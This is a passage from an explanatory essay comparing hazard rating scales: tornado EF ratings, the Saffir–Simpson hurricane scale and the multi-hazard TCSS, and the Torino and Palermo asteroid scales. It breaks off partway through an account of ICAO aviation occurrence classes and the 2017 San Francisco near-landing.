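Building quality also affects ratings, mainly because surveyors now examine it more strictly. The house in Fujita's 1971 photograph of F5 damage would probably not qualify as well built today. At Hackleburg, Alabama, in 2011, a tornado swept away dozens of houses along its path, but surveyors explicitly recorded only one as anchored to its foundation. They still rated the tornado EF5, partly because it had thrown vehicles 150 to 200 yards. At Joplin, Missouri, in the same year, an initial survey found EF5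 damage to 22 houses, but the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) later concluded that weaker winds could have caused the damage to all of them. The Joplin tornado kept its EF5 rating, which other researchers defended by pointing out that it had moved concrete parking stops.

Lyza and colleagues suggest that lowering the EF5 threshold to 190 mph would restore the old frequency of top ratings, but by their own counts it might overshoot. From 1973 to January 2007, 0.16% of tornadoes rated F1 or higher were rated F5. From then until the end of 2022, the EF5 share was 0.10%, and the lower threshold would have raised it to 0.27%. That figure falls to 0.17% only if the extreme outbreak of April 2011 is left out, and they left out no outbreak from the earlier period. Still, the counts support their main point, that a small change in the rules can create or remove a "drought" of EF5s.

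The gap ended because a tornado near Enderlin, North Dakota, hit a freight train on 20 June 2025. Surveyors first rated the tornado a high-end EF3 because they lacked the standard indicators to rate it higher. According to Western University (2025), whose researchers helped with the later analysis, it derailed 33 rail cars, including loaded grain cars of about 130 tonnes each, and threw an empty 33-tonne tanker car more than 145 metres. Engineers calculated the wind speeds needed to tip the grain cars and lift the tanker. In October, the National Weather Service's *Enderlin Tornado #1 Upgraded to EF-5* (2025) announced the new rating, with estimated winds of more than 210 mph.

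Rail cars are not among the 28 indicators, but they may be better evidence than most houses because their weights and dimensions are known, while raters have to guess how well a house was nailed together. Without the train, the rating would presumably have stayed at EF3. Ending the gap required only that raters accept a different kind of damage as evidence, not stronger winds or better-built houses.

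### The case for rating by damage

The best argument for the present system is that damage is the only evidence of how strong nearly every tornado was. Research radars reach very few tornadoes, mostly on the Great Plains. If the Weather Service raised ratings wherever it had radar data, the tornadoes that researchers chased would be rated higher than equally strong ones elsewhere, and a map of EF5s would partly reflect where the researchers had driven.

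Damage also lets meteorologists rate tornadoes from long before radar existed. The tornado historian Thomas Grazulis used historical documents to assign ratings back to about 1880. The resulting series is not uniform. Lyza and colleagues distinguish four periods with different rating methods, and destruction of a house that would once have been rated F5 is now usually rated EF4. But using radar to rate a few recent tornadoes would add another inconsistency to the series.

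These arguments are convincing for a historical record but much weaker for engineering, because someone designing a hospital needs to know how strong tornadoes are, including those that hit only open fields. Wurman and colleagues warn that hazard models and building standards may need to assume stronger winds than the ratings imply.

ASCE and the American Meteorological Society have been working since 2014 on a standard, *Wind Speed Estimation in Tornadoes*. According to *On the Current Revision of the EF-Scale*, it will standardise the EF scale for the first time and is also planned to include methods based on radar and patterns of fallen trees. Western University's *How are tornadoes rated using the EF scale?* said the standard would hopefully be ready for the 2026 storm season.

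The Weather Service could allow several rating methods without merging their results by publishing the damage rating in one column and any measured wind speed in another. The El Reno tornado would then appear as both EF3 and 295 mph, and researchers comparing it with a tornado from 1880 would use only the EF3 rating.

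## Rating by a single measured quantity: hurricane categories

Meteorologists can usually measure or estimate a hurricane's wind days before it reaches land, whereas they rarely measure a tornado's. The Saffir–Simpson scale assigns a hurricane a category from 1 to 5 based only on its maximum sustained wind, which is the highest one-minute average at a height of 10 metres. Wind is a proxy for the damage people should expect, so a category is a warning about potential harm.

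Herbert Saffir, a structural engineer in Miami, created a damage scale in 1969. Robert Simpson, then director of the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), soon added storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes ashore. Simpson had surveyed the Mississippi coast after Hurricane Camille in 1969 and wanted to persuade people to leave in time. According to Local 10's *New study contemplates a climate-fueled Category 6 future* (2024), the prototype included evacuation advice for each category.

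The wind speeds and damage descriptions below come from the National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale*. The last two columns come from a table by NOAA, the center's parent agency. They were part of the original scale and no longer apply.

| Category | Sustained wind (mph) | Wind damage to well-built frame houses | Original central pressure (millibars) | Original storm surge (metres) |
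|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74–95 | Some damage to roofs and siding | Over 980 | 1.0–1.7 |
| 2 | 96–110 | Major damage to roofs and siding | 965–979 | 1.8–2.6 |
| 3 | 111–129 | Major damage, or loss of roof decking and gable ends | 945–964 | 2.7–3.8 |
| 4 | 130–156 | Loss of most of the roof, some outer walls or both | 920–944 | 3.9–5.6 |
| 5 | 157 or more | A high percentage of houses destroyed | Under 920 | Over 5.6 |

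### Dropping pressure and surge

Pressure was a proxy for wind because a storm strengthens as its central pressure falls, and in the 1970s pressure was much easier to measure. Aircraft can now measure the winds directly, as the NHC's Chris Landsea explains in CBS News' *Hurricane Categories Revised to Lessen Confusion*. Sources give different dates for the change. Landsea puts it about a decade before 2010 in Claims Journal's *Hurricane Scale No Longer Has Storm Surge, Inland Flooding Estimates* (2010), while *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale* (Wehner and Kossin, 2024) dates it to 2010.

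The NHC removed storm surge from the hurricane scale in 2010 because the surge heights it listed were often wrong. Surge depends on wind, but also on a storm's size and forward speed, the depth of the water near the shore and the shape of the coast. Hurricane Ike reached Texas in 2008 with Category 2 winds and a surge of 15 to 20 feet (about 4.6 to 6.1 metres), which the old scale associated with Category 4 or 5. Landsea estimated that the same storm would have produced a surge of only about 8 feet at Daytona Beach, on Florida's Atlantic coast, where the water offshore is deeper. Hurricane Charley had Category 4 winds in 2004, but NOAA (2010) gives its peak surge as only 6 to 7 feet.

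Although forecasters had predicted Ike's extreme surge, emergency managers reported that many residents would not evacuate because the storm was only a Category 2 or 3, according to the National Weather Service's *Experimental Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* (2009). Removing surge from the definition could not solve this problem, since Ike would still be a Category 2 today. The change made the category an accurate measure of wind, but surge then had to be communicated separately. The NHC introduced surge maps in 2014 and a storm surge warning in 2017.

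### The case for wind alone

Wind speed is quick to report, and converting it to a category requires no judgement about building quality. The Water Environment Federation's *Category 6* (2024) attributes the focus on wind largely to convenience and clarity, because wind speed typically correlates with a storm's more destructive forces. Forecasters also had little else to offer for a long time. In the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *You're gonna need a bigger number*, NHC director Michael Brennan recalls that thirty years ago they could tell people how strong a hurricane was at that moment, but not much about where it would go or what hazards it would bring.

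Using one variable also makes storms easy to compare across generations. Local 10 counts 962 hurricanes in a 172-year Atlantic record, and 40 of those hurricanes reached Category 5.

Forecasts of a hurricane's category are less reliable than the scale's simplicity implies. *Adequately reflecting the severity of tropical cyclones* (Bloemendaal, 2021) reports that the NHC's wind forecasts for the 2018 season had an average error of 2.6 metres per second at 12 hours and 6.7 at three days. The three-day error is equal to 15 mph, the full width of Category 2.

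### Deaths from water and wind

The main objection to the scale is that water kills far more people than wind. In *New data from the past ten years*, Brennan, Brown and Pope give the causes of direct deaths from Atlantic storms in the United States.

| Cause | 1963–2012 | 2013–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Storm surge | 49% | 11% |
| Freshwater flooding from rain | 27% | 57% |
| Wind | 8% | 12% |
| Surf and rip currents | 6% | 15% |
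| Incidents at sea | 6% | 3% |
| Tornadoes | 3% | 2% |
| Other | 1% | 1% |

Wind caused only about a tenth of the deaths in both periods, so the objection does not depend on the choice of decade. The apparent shift from surge to rain is less certain because the recent percentages cover just 442 deaths, according to FOX Weather's *Most deaths during hurricanes caused by flooding from rainfall, study finds*, and a few storms account for many of them. The hurricane specialist Lowry points out that Hurricane Ian caused 41 of the 50 surge deaths. Without Ian, surge would account for about 2% of the total. Hurricane Harvey caused 65 of the roughly 250 deaths from freshwater flooding. The figures also exclude Hurricane Maria's deaths in Puerto Rico because no definitive causes are available for them.

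However, a hurricane's category is a better guide to deaths than wind's 12% share of direct deaths suggests. Nearly as many people died indirectly as directly in 2013–2022, from causes such as carbon monoxide poisoning, heat after the storm and lack of medical care. About 75% of these indirect deaths followed landfalls by major hurricanes (Category 3 or higher), which often cause long power cuts.

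### Low categories and large losses

Hurricane Florence is a strong example for the critics. It reached North Carolina in 2018 with winds of about 92 mph, which made it a Category 1. The category did not reflect its extreme surge of 3.35 metres or its rainfall of about 913 millimetres, because the scale measures only wind speed. Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues (2025) put the death toll at 55 in *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system*.

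Sandy, in 2012, also had Category 1 winds at landfall, yet it caused more than $70 billion in damage. Most of that damage occurred around New York City, about 150 km north of where the centre came ashore. The storm was exceptionally large, and the shape of the coast there raised the surge above 4 metres. A scale that included surge would have helped only if forecasters had rated New York separately. Part of the loss also reflects how many people and valuable buildings were exposed, which no rating of the storm itself could capture. The earthquakes in Haiti and Chile showed the same limit.

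Hurricanes Charley in 2004 and Ian in 2022 struck the same part of Florida at the same category. Local 10 reports that Charley caused $16 billion in damage and over 30 deaths, while Ian caused $112 billion in damage and over 150 deaths. Ian was much larger, and its storm surge reached 15 feet, compared with Charley's 7. Eighteen years of coastal development and inflation probably explain some of the difference in cost, but not the difference in surge.

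### The open top and "Category 6"

Category 5 has no upper limit, so a hurricane with winds of 160 mph gets the same rating as one with winds of 195. Wehner and Kossin explored a hypothetical Category 6 for winds above 192 mph (86 metres per second), which would restrict Category 5 to 157–192 mph. They found 197 Category 5 storms worldwide between 1980 and 2021. Five would have qualified for the new level: Haiyan (2013), Patricia (2015), Meranti (2016), Goni (2020) and Surigae (2021). All five occurred in the last nine years of the period, and none was in the Atlantic.

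With so few storms, the trend is hard to judge from the storms alone. The uncorrected records also show eight storms above the threshold in the western Pacific between 1955 and 1966, but Wehner and Kossin discount these because the methods of the time overestimated wind speeds. As further evidence, they use the theoretical maximum wind that the ocean and atmosphere could support. This was 2.6 times as likely to exceed the Category 6 threshold in 1999–2018 as in the previous twenty years.

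Simpson opposed a sixth category and said in 1991 that the potential wind damage above Category 5 strength was "immaterial". The NHC's descriptions support him, since they use "catastrophic damage" for both Category 4 and Category 5. Good Morning America reports another worry, that a Category 6 would make lower categories look less dangerous and discourage people from evacuating. Brennan is mainly concerned about water and wants people to pay more attention to each hazard and less to the category. A new level for wind would add no information about flooding.

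Wehner and Kossin concede the point about water and say they are not proposing to change the scale. They want to raise awareness that climate change is increasing the wind risk from the strongest storms. Reporting the measured wind speed can do that without a new category. The case against Category 6 is stronger for warnings, because people in the path of a 160 mph hurricane are already told to leave.

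Simpson's argument works less well for engineers. Stronger winds can do no further damage to a timber house that is already destroyed, but a concrete tower might survive winds of 160 mph and fail at 195 mph.

### A scale for wind, surge and rain

The Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale (TCSS), which Bloemendaal describes, rates wind, storm surge and rain separately from 0 to 5, then combines the ratings. It keeps the Saffir–Simpson thresholds for wind. The surge categories start at 0.75 metres and reach Category 5 at 4 metres. Rain reaches Category 5 above 750 millimetres. Bloemendaal acknowledges that the choice of thresholds is subjective.

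The combined category follows the maximum rule, with additions for storms that are dangerous in several ways:

- It is never lower than the highest of the three ratings.
- If two hazards share the highest rating, and that rating is 3 or 4, the combined category is one level higher. A storm rated 3 for wind, 3 for surge and 1 for rain becomes a Category 4.
- A storm is a Category 6 if two hazards are rated 5, or if one is rated 5 and the others 4.

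Florence scores 1 for wind, 4 for surge and 5 for rain, so it becomes a Category 5. Sandy rises only from Category 1 to 2 at its landfall point, but its surge near New York would have been a Category 5. The TCSS therefore allows different ratings for different places, as earthquake intensity scales do.

Bloemendaal applied the TCSS to 90 landfalls from 1996 to 2018, and 63 of them rated above their wind category. Of the 20 costliest US storms in that period, 16 rated Category 3 or above. This is weaker evidence for the scale than it seems, because the TCSS can never rate a storm below its wind category and usually rates it higher. It would place more of the costly storms in the top categories even if its extra levels were poorly chosen. A better test would also count highly rated storms that did little damage.

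### How people read the categories

People tend to misread the current scale. Each category brings about four times the wind damage of the one below, according to an NHC estimate in Scientific American's *Hurricane Dorian Was Worthy of a Category 6 Rating*, so a Category 5 would do about 256 times as much wind damage as a Category 1. Mol and colleagues cite research finding that most people think potential damage rises linearly with the category. In surveys they describe about Hurricanes Laura and Sally, several people said they typically evacuate only for Category 3 and above. Sally, a Category 2, dropped around 30 inches of rain, which many respondents said surprised them.

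To test whether the TCSS would help, Mol and colleagues recruited 4,000 residents of US coastal states for an online experiment in autumn 2024. Each person read warnings about ten invented hurricanes, with the forecast wind speed, surge height and rainfall for each. One group also saw the Saffir–Simpson category, while the other saw the combined TCSS category and a rating for each hazard.

The TCSS group identified the main hazard correctly for an average of 3.7 of the ten storms, compared with 1.3 for the Saffir–Simpson group. But the correct answer was defined as the hazard with the highest TCSS rating, and only the TCSS group could see those ratings, so the quiz partly tested whether people could pick out the largest number. Even so, 1.3 is a poor score, since answering "wind" every time would have got two right.

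The effect on evacuation was smaller and went both ways. Participants rated how likely they were to leave on a five-point scale:

| Storms | Saffir–Simpson group | TCSS group |
|---|---|---|
| TCSS category at least two levels higher (4 storms) | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Same category on both scales (2 storms) | 3.1 | 2.7 |

Mol and colleagues had predicted the increase but expected no difference for storms with the same category. The drop they found instead was the larger effect, at about 0.3 standard deviations compared with 0.2 for the increase. They suggest that 8 feet of surge sounds less alarming once a warning labels it Category 2. That may prevent some unnecessary evacuations, but one of the two storms had winds of 120 mph, and people often decide to leave at Category 3.

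Their statistical model also estimates how much each hazard affected willingness to evacuate. In the Saffir–Simpson group, one extra category of wind raised the model's index of willingness by 0.45, one of rain by 0.15, and one of surge by roughly zero. In the TCSS group, the increases were 0.34, 0.32 and 0.08, so rain mattered almost as much as wind, but surge still had little influence. Ten storms are too few to separate the effects of the three hazards cleanly, and participants were stating their intentions with no real storm approaching.

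Mol and colleagues conclude that forecasters should strongly consider moving to a scale like the TCSS, which most of them helped to design. The experiment gives clearer support for showing people a rating for each hazard than for combining the ratings into one category. The TCSS group saw both, so finding out which one made the difference would require a third group that saw the three separate ratings without an overall category.

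## Ordered levels or a continuous number: the Torino and Palermo asteroid scales

The Torino and Palermo scales rate possible asteroid impacts, whereas a hurricane category describes a storm that already exists. The orbit of a newly discovered asteroid is uncertain, and further observations nearly always show that it will miss. Both scales therefore account for the probability of an impact as well as its size, so they measure risk and not severity alone. They start from the same forecast, which Torino converts to a level from 0 to 10 and Palermo converts to a continuous number.

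Both scales use kinetic energy as a proxy for the consequences of an impact (Rumpf, Lewis and Atkinson, 2016, *Utilizing Risk to Define Thresholds for Impact Threat Response Actions*). Neither accounts for where the asteroid would hit, so one heading for a city gets the same rating as one heading for the open ocean.

### Torino's levels

Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presented a first version of the Torino scale in 1995. Astronomers adopted a revised version at a meeting in Turin (Torino) in June 1999. According to *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (Binzel, 2000), the scale is meant to show how much public concern a close encounter within the next century warrants.

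An object's Torino level depends on its probability of impact, p, and its impact energy, E, in megatons of TNT. The conditions in the table are simplified from the encyclopedia article *Torino scale*, and the meanings come from NASA. In the formula, p is written as a decimal, so 1% is 0.01.

| Level | Colour band | Probability | Energy condition | Meaning and advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Any | E below 1, or E × p^1.5 below 0.0001 | No hazard |
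| 1 | Green | Under 1% | E at least 1, and E × p^1.5 from 0.0001 to 0.1 | Routine discovery; no cause for public concern |
| 2 | Yellow | Under 1% | E × p^1.5 from 0.1 to 100 | Merits astronomers' attention, but not the public's |
| 3 | Yellow | 1–99% | E from 1 to 100 | Possible local destruction; merits public attention if under a decade away |
| 4 | Yellow | 1–99% | E at least 100, and E × p^1.5 below 100 | Possible regional devastation; same advice as Level 3 |
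| 5 | Orange | 1–99% | E below 100,000, and E × p^1.5 at least 100 | Serious threat of regional devastation; governments may need plans if under a decade away |
| 6 | Orange | Under 1% | E × p^1.5 at least 100 | Serious threat of global catastrophe; governments may need plans if under three decades away |
| 7 | Orange | 1–99% | E at least 100,000 | Unprecedented threat of global catastrophe; international planning warranted |
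| 8 | Red | 99% or more | E from 1 to 100 | Certain collision, local destruction |
| 9 | Red | 99% or more | E from 100 to 100,000 | Certain collision, regional devastation |
| 10 | Red | 99% or more | E at least 100,000 | Certain collision, global climatic catastrophe |

With the exponent of 1.5, ten times the impact energy offsets a probability about 4.6 times lower. If the scale used expected energy, p × E, it would offset a probability ten times lower. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, object that Torino therefore gives too little weight to very large impacts.

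They also object that Torino gives the same score to an impact 90 days away and one 90 years away. Binzel's answer was to report the level "inseparably with the date of close encounter". The advice for several levels depends on that date, so a Torino rating is incomplete without it.

### Palermo's comparison with the background

Chesley and colleagues proposed the Palermo scale for specialists, and named it after the city whose observatory discovered the first asteroid. Its formula is

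PS = log₁₀(p / (f × T)), with f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

Here T is the number of years until the possible impact, and f is the background frequency, the average number of impacts per year with an energy of at least E. For rare impacts, f × T is roughly the chance that some object will hit Earth with at least that energy by the same date anyway. A value of 0 means the asteroid poses as much risk as this background. A value of 1 means ten times as much, and −2 means a hundredth.

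Chesley and colleagues also interpret the ratio as the asteroid's expected energy relative to the energy that similar objects should deliver over the same years. This gives the same formula if "similar" means having about 0.54 to 1.87 times the asteroid's energy.

Dividing by T gives threats far in the future a low score. As an extreme test, Chesley and colleagues consider a one-in-a-million chance that the large asteroid Eros will hit Earth in about a million years. The expected energy is 160 megatons, but the Palermo value is only −3.9.

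Asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile discovered on 27 December 2024, is a more practical example. Astronomers soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The European Space Agency's estimate of the impact probability peaked at 2.8% on 18 February 2025 (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, 2025). The possible impact was then 7.84 years away and would have released about 8 megatons of energy.

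At that energy f is about 0.0057, or one impact every 175 years. Multiplying by 7.84 gives a background chance of about 4.5%. The ratio of 2.8% to 4.5% is about 0.62, and its logarithm is about −0.2. The asteroid was therefore about 60% as likely to hit Earth by the end of 2032 as all other objects of at least its energy combined. NASA's probability of 3.1% gave −0.18. Both agencies' figures put the asteroid at Torino Level 3, because the probability was above 1% and the energy was between 1 and 100 megatons.

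The background frequency is less certain than the formula suggests. For 10 megatons, the formula gives one impact every 210 years. Spaceflight Now's *Study reduces risks of asteroid impact* describes a 2002 analysis that found one every 400 to 1,000 years, although its author, Brown, cautioned that this might be a lower limit on the risk. If the same correction applied at 8 megatons, 2024 YR4's Palermo score would have peaked between about 0.1 and 0.5, above the background. The ranking of asteroids of similar size would barely change, but an asteroid that scores 0 under the current formula would pose a greater risk than the background, not an equal one.

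### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

NASA recalculated both ratings as new observations arrived.

| Date | Probability of Earth impact in 2032 | Torino | Palermo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2024 | 0.096% | 1 | −1.73 |
| 24 January 2025 | 0.91% | 1 | −0.69 |
| 27 January | 1.2% | 3 | −0.57 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 | −0.18 |
| 20 February | 0.27% | 1 | −1.23 |
| 23 February | 0.004% | 0 | −3.08 |

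ESA says this pattern is expected. On 22 January astronomers knew where the asteroid would pass only to within about 3.4 million km either way, and Earth took up a tiny part of that range. By 18 February the margin had shrunk to 458,000 km. Earth was still inside the range and took up more of it, so the probability of impact rose. On 23 February the margin was 207,000 km, and the best estimate had the asteroid passing 268,000 km from Earth. The probability fell sharply because Earth was now outside the range.

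A collision was still unlikely when the estimated probability reached 3.1%. If such estimates are well calibrated, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3% will miss. Analysts could not have corrected for the rise in advance, because any new observation might have ended it.

As the chance of hitting Earth disappeared, a chance of hitting the Moon remained. It reached 4.3% after the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid in May 2025, which was higher than the chance of an Earth impact had ever been. The Torino level stayed at 0, because both scales rate only collisions with Earth. That was right for people on the ground, but satellite operators had some reason for concern, because one estimate was that a lunar impact would throw about 100,000 tons of debris into space. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026)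 reports that Webb's observations of February 2026 have since ruled out an impact on Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years, and puts the asteroid's diameter at about 61 metres.

### Advice attached to levels

The main advantage of levels is that astronomers can attach advice to them. Anyone who hears "Level 3" can look up a short paragraph explaining that the damage would be local, that new observations will most likely reduce the level to 0, and that the public should pay attention only if the possible impact is less than a decade away. A Palermo value of −0.18 means nothing to someone who doesn't know about background risk or logarithms. World Wide Words' *Palermo scale* criticizes negative values for seeming to imply "a less than zero chance of impact".

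Chesley and colleagues accept this. They designed the Palermo scale for communication among astronomers, and they think the features that make the Torino scale awkward for specialists make it more effective with the public.

But the words attached to a level can also alarm people unnecessarily. TerraDaily's *Asteroid Danger Scale Developed* (1999) announced the scale and explained that 0 or 1 means "virtually no chance of impact or damage". However, the official label for Level 1 was "Events meriting careful monitoring", and the press exaggerated the danger from Level 1 asteroids. Binzel told MIT News that some critics said the scale was scaring people, "the opposite of what was intended".

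Astronomers reworded the Torino scale in 2005. Level 1 became "Normal", and its description now says that there is no cause for public attention or concern. The Planetary Society's *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* notes that the numbering, colours and calculations stayed the same. This was sensible because a Level 1 from 2003 and a Level 1 from 2025 still describe the same combinations of probability and energy. Changing the thresholds would have made earlier and later ratings inconsistent, as changes in tornado ratings did.

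It is unclear whether the new wording has calmed the coverage. Twenty years later, Stahl (2025) was still complaining about headlines announcing "doomsday asteroids" in *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)*. Attention also depends on luck. The asteroid Apophis spent four days at Level 4 in December 2004, the highest level any object has reached, but according to *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, few people heard about it because it happened largely over Christmas.

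### Ranking by a continuous number

Specialists need the Palermo scale mainly because nearly all the possible impacts they find are at Torino Level 0. They have limited telescope time and must decide which of these objects to observe first. Between 23 February and 18 March 2025, the asteroid 2024 YR4 stayed at Level 0 while its Palermo value fell from −3.08 to −5.38, a 200-fold reduction in risk.

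The number also separates cases at higher levels. Only three asteroids have ever risen above Torino Level 1:

| Asteroid | Year of rating | Possible impact | Torino | Palermo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apophis | 2004 | 2029 | 4 | 1.10 |
| 2004 VD17 | 2006 | 2102 | 2 | −0.25 |
| 2024 YR4 | 2025 | 2032 | 3 | −0.18 |

Apophis was only one level above 2024 YR4 on the Torino scale, but its Palermo value was 1.28 higher, which means it posed about 19 times as much risk relative to the background. Their peak impact probabilities were similar, at just under 3% for Apophis and just over 3% for 2024 YR4, but the published ratings for Apophis imply an energy of roughly 1,500 megatons, almost 200 times that of 2024 YR4. The other two asteroids differ by one level on Torino but are almost equal on Palermo, even though one possible impact was 96 years away and the other less than eight.

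The Palermo scale can also rate possible impacts more than 100 years away, which the Torino scale does not cover. In September 2002, the asteroid with the highest Palermo value was 1950 DA, at 0.17, for a possible collision in 2880.

However, the Palermo scale's decimals are more precise than the data justify. In February 2025 ESA could estimate only that 2024 YR4 was between 40 and 90 metres wide. Energy rises with the cube of the diameter, so at the same density and speed the impact could have released about 3 to 35 megatons. At a probability of 2.8%, the Palermo value would lie between about −0.5 and 0.3, so astronomers could not tell whether the asteroid's risk was above or below the background risk. The Torino level would be 3 throughout that range, just as most of the disputed estimates of Haiti's death toll would fall within the same tenfold step. If the estimates fell on both sides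 of a border between levels, however, the level would be uncertain too.

The Palermo scale can also give a harmless asteroid a high score. Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid a few metres across that is certain to hit Earth in one day, with an energy of 1 kiloton (0.001 megatons). The formula gives about 7.5 such impacts a year, so the background chance for that one day is about 2%. The Palermo value is therefore 1.7, higher than Apophis ever scored, although the asteroid would break up high in the atmosphere and rates 0 on the Torino scale. Chesley and colleagues recognise the problem and advise users to consider the energy separately when a collision is very probable.

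The Palermo scale's own guidance also divides its values into rough levels. Under this guidance, values above 0 should be reported to the public, values between −2 and 0 are of moderate public interest, and values between −5 and −3 are for professionals only. People who have to act on a continuous number still need thresholds, though they can choose them later.

### Borders between distant levels

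Any scale with levels will put some nearly identical cases at different levels. Chesley and colleagues argue that the Torino scale makes this worse, because neighbouring regions of its chart do not always have consecutive numbers.

This happened to 2024 YR4. When its probability rose from 0.91% to 1.2%, it went straight from Level 1 to Level 3, because Level 2 is only for impacts of at least 100 megatons. Its Palermo value rose by just 0.12, which corresponds to an increase in risk of about a third. The conditions allow much larger jumps:

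- At a probability of 1% and an energy of 100,000 megatons, Levels 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7 all meet, so a tiny revision could move an asteroid from 2 to 7.
- An asteroid with an energy between 1 and 100 megatons goes from Level 3 to Level 8 when its probability reaches 99%.
- An asteroid that is certain to hit is at Level 0 if its energy is just under 1 megaton, and at Level 8 if it is just over.

The jump from 1 to 3 did little harm, because the colour changed only from green to yellow, the next band, and 1% is a reasonable point to tell the public. According to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026), the International Asteroid Warning Network also used the 1% threshold, sending the United Nations its first formal asteroid warning two days after the probability passed it. The network would have needed a threshold for that decision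 whichever scale astronomers used.

The border between 0 and 8 is much harder to defend. Chesley and colleagues estimate that astronomers who know only an asteroid's brightness can usually work out its mass to within a factor of about two. Near 1 megaton, they would not know whether to announce "no hazard" or a certain collision capable of local destruction. "No hazard" can also be wrong, as with the asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013. It injured around 1,500 people, but because its energy was about 0.5 megatons, it would have been at Level 0 even if astronomers had known for certain that it was coming.

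The jump from Level 3 to Level 8 exposes a fault in the wording of Level 3. The level covers every probability from 1% to 99%, yet NASA says new observations will most likely return the asteroid to Level 0. That is no longer true when the probability rises from 3% to 90%. An asteroid on a collision course might not stay at 90% for long, since a few days of observations can change the probability enormously, but people would most need correct advice during those days. Splitting Level 3 at 50% would fix the problem, though it would add a level to the scale.

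### Arithmetic with levels and with Palermo values

Stevens's warning about averaging ordinal levels applies especially to the Torino scale. The average of 1 and 3 is 2, but an asteroid that spends a week at Level 1 and a week at Level 3 has not been a Level 2 on average. Level 2 describes a bigger impact with a probability below 1%, and 2024 YR4 never fitted that description.

Adding Torino levels is also misleading. Chesley and colleagues list eight possible impacts between 2039 and 2048 for the asteroid 1997 XF11, based on observations up to March 1998. Five were at Level 1. Adding these would give Level 5, a serious threat of regional devastation. The official approach is to rate each date separately and, if a summary is useful, to give the highest level, which is 1 here. This avoids overstating the threat but discards information, since an asteroid with five possible Level 1 impacts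 gets the same summary as an asteroid with one.

On the Palermo scale, astronomers can combine the risks from different possible impact dates by adding the ratios, p / (f × T), and then taking the logarithm. For 1997 XF11 the ratios add up to 0.46, which gives a total of −0.34, compared with −0.45 for the most dangerous date alone. Adding the Palermo values themselves, which gives about −15.3, is wrong because it would make an asteroid look safer the more chances it had to hit Earth.

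The order of Torino's levels reflects how strongly an asteroid warrants a response, not the expected loss. A Level 7 asteroid has at least a 1% chance of releasing at least 100,000 megatons, so its expected energy is at least 1,000 megatons. A Level 8 asteroid releases less than 100 megatons, but it ranks higher because the collision is certain and people may have to evacuate. Binzel acknowledges that there is "no unique or perfect translation" of impact forecasts into one dimension.

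Counting the asteroids at each level is legitimate, because the count doesn't depend on the distance between levels. Stahl reports, for example, that between zero and six asteroids a year have reached Level 1 since 2002. A rise in that count could result from better telescopes alone, since astronomers can rate only the asteroids they find.

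## Actual harm or potential harm: aviation occurrences

Asteroid ratings concern only potential harm, because the impact has not happened. Aviation investigators know the outcome when they classify an event, so they have to decide how to treat a flight that landed safely after hundreds of people nearly died.

### Accident, serious incident and incident

Countries classify such events by the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), which belongs to a treaty signed in Chicago in 1944, defines these classes:

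- In an accident, someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft suffers damage that weakens it and would normally need major repair, or the aircraft is missing or completely inaccessible.
- An incident is any other event that affects or could affect the safety of operation.
- A serious incident is an incident whose circumstances indicate "a high probability of an accident".

An event is an accident if it meets any one of the accident criteria, all of which concern what actually happened. A broken arm is enough to meet them, unlike a broken finger. An engine falling off is an accident even if nothing else is damaged. An emergency evacuation is an accident only if someone is seriously hurt or the aircraft has significant damage.

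To count as an accident or serious incident, an occurrence on a crewed aircraft must also happen between the time the first person boards for a flight and the time everyone has left. IFALPA (2023), the international federation of pilots' associations, calls these definitions too restrictive because serious damage to an empty aircraft can also offer lessons, but no ICAO rule requires an investigation.

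ICAO notes that the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". For an airliner, the two classes also have nearly the same consequences:

| Class | Must the country where it happened notify the other countries involved? | Must it investigate? |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Yes | Yes |
| Serious incident | Yes | Yes if the aircraft's maximum mass is over 2,250 kg; otherwise ICAO recommends it |
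| Other incident | Only if somebody is going to investigate | No |

Near misses gained this status gradually. In 1994, ICAO introduced rules for notifying and investigating serious incidents, and in 2010 it added a rule specifically for aircraft over 2,250 kg.

"High probability" is hard to judge after the event, so since 2020 ICAO has offered a test. Investigators ask whether the incident could credibly have become an accident. If so, they use the defences that remained, such as crew training, air traffic control and alarms, as a proxy for the probability, and ignore those that had already failed. The remaining defences were "effective" if several of them would have had to fail together for an accident to happen, and "limited" if few or none were left or only luck prevented an accident. The event is classed as a serious incident if an accident was credible and the defences were limited.

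### The near-landing at San Francisco

Shortly before midnight on 7 July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 with 140 people on board was approaching San Francisco, cleared to land on runway 28R. The parallel runway, 28L, was closed and dark, and the pilots, who expected to see two lit runways, lined up with the taxiway to the right of 28R. Four airliners were waiting on the taxiway to take off. The five aircraft together had seats for more than 1,000 people.

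The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, gives the timeline from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation. At 300 feet the pilots saw lights ahead and asked whether the runway was clear. The controller correctly answered that nobody else was on 28R, but the aircraft was not heading for 28R. The captain of the first waiting aircraft then asked "Where is that guy going?" over the radio.

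The A320 passed over that aircraft at 100 feet. Two seconds later the A320's pilots increased power to abandon the landing, and the controller ordered them to do so two seconds after that. The A320 descended to 60 feet over the second aircraft before it climbed. It landed normally on its second approach.

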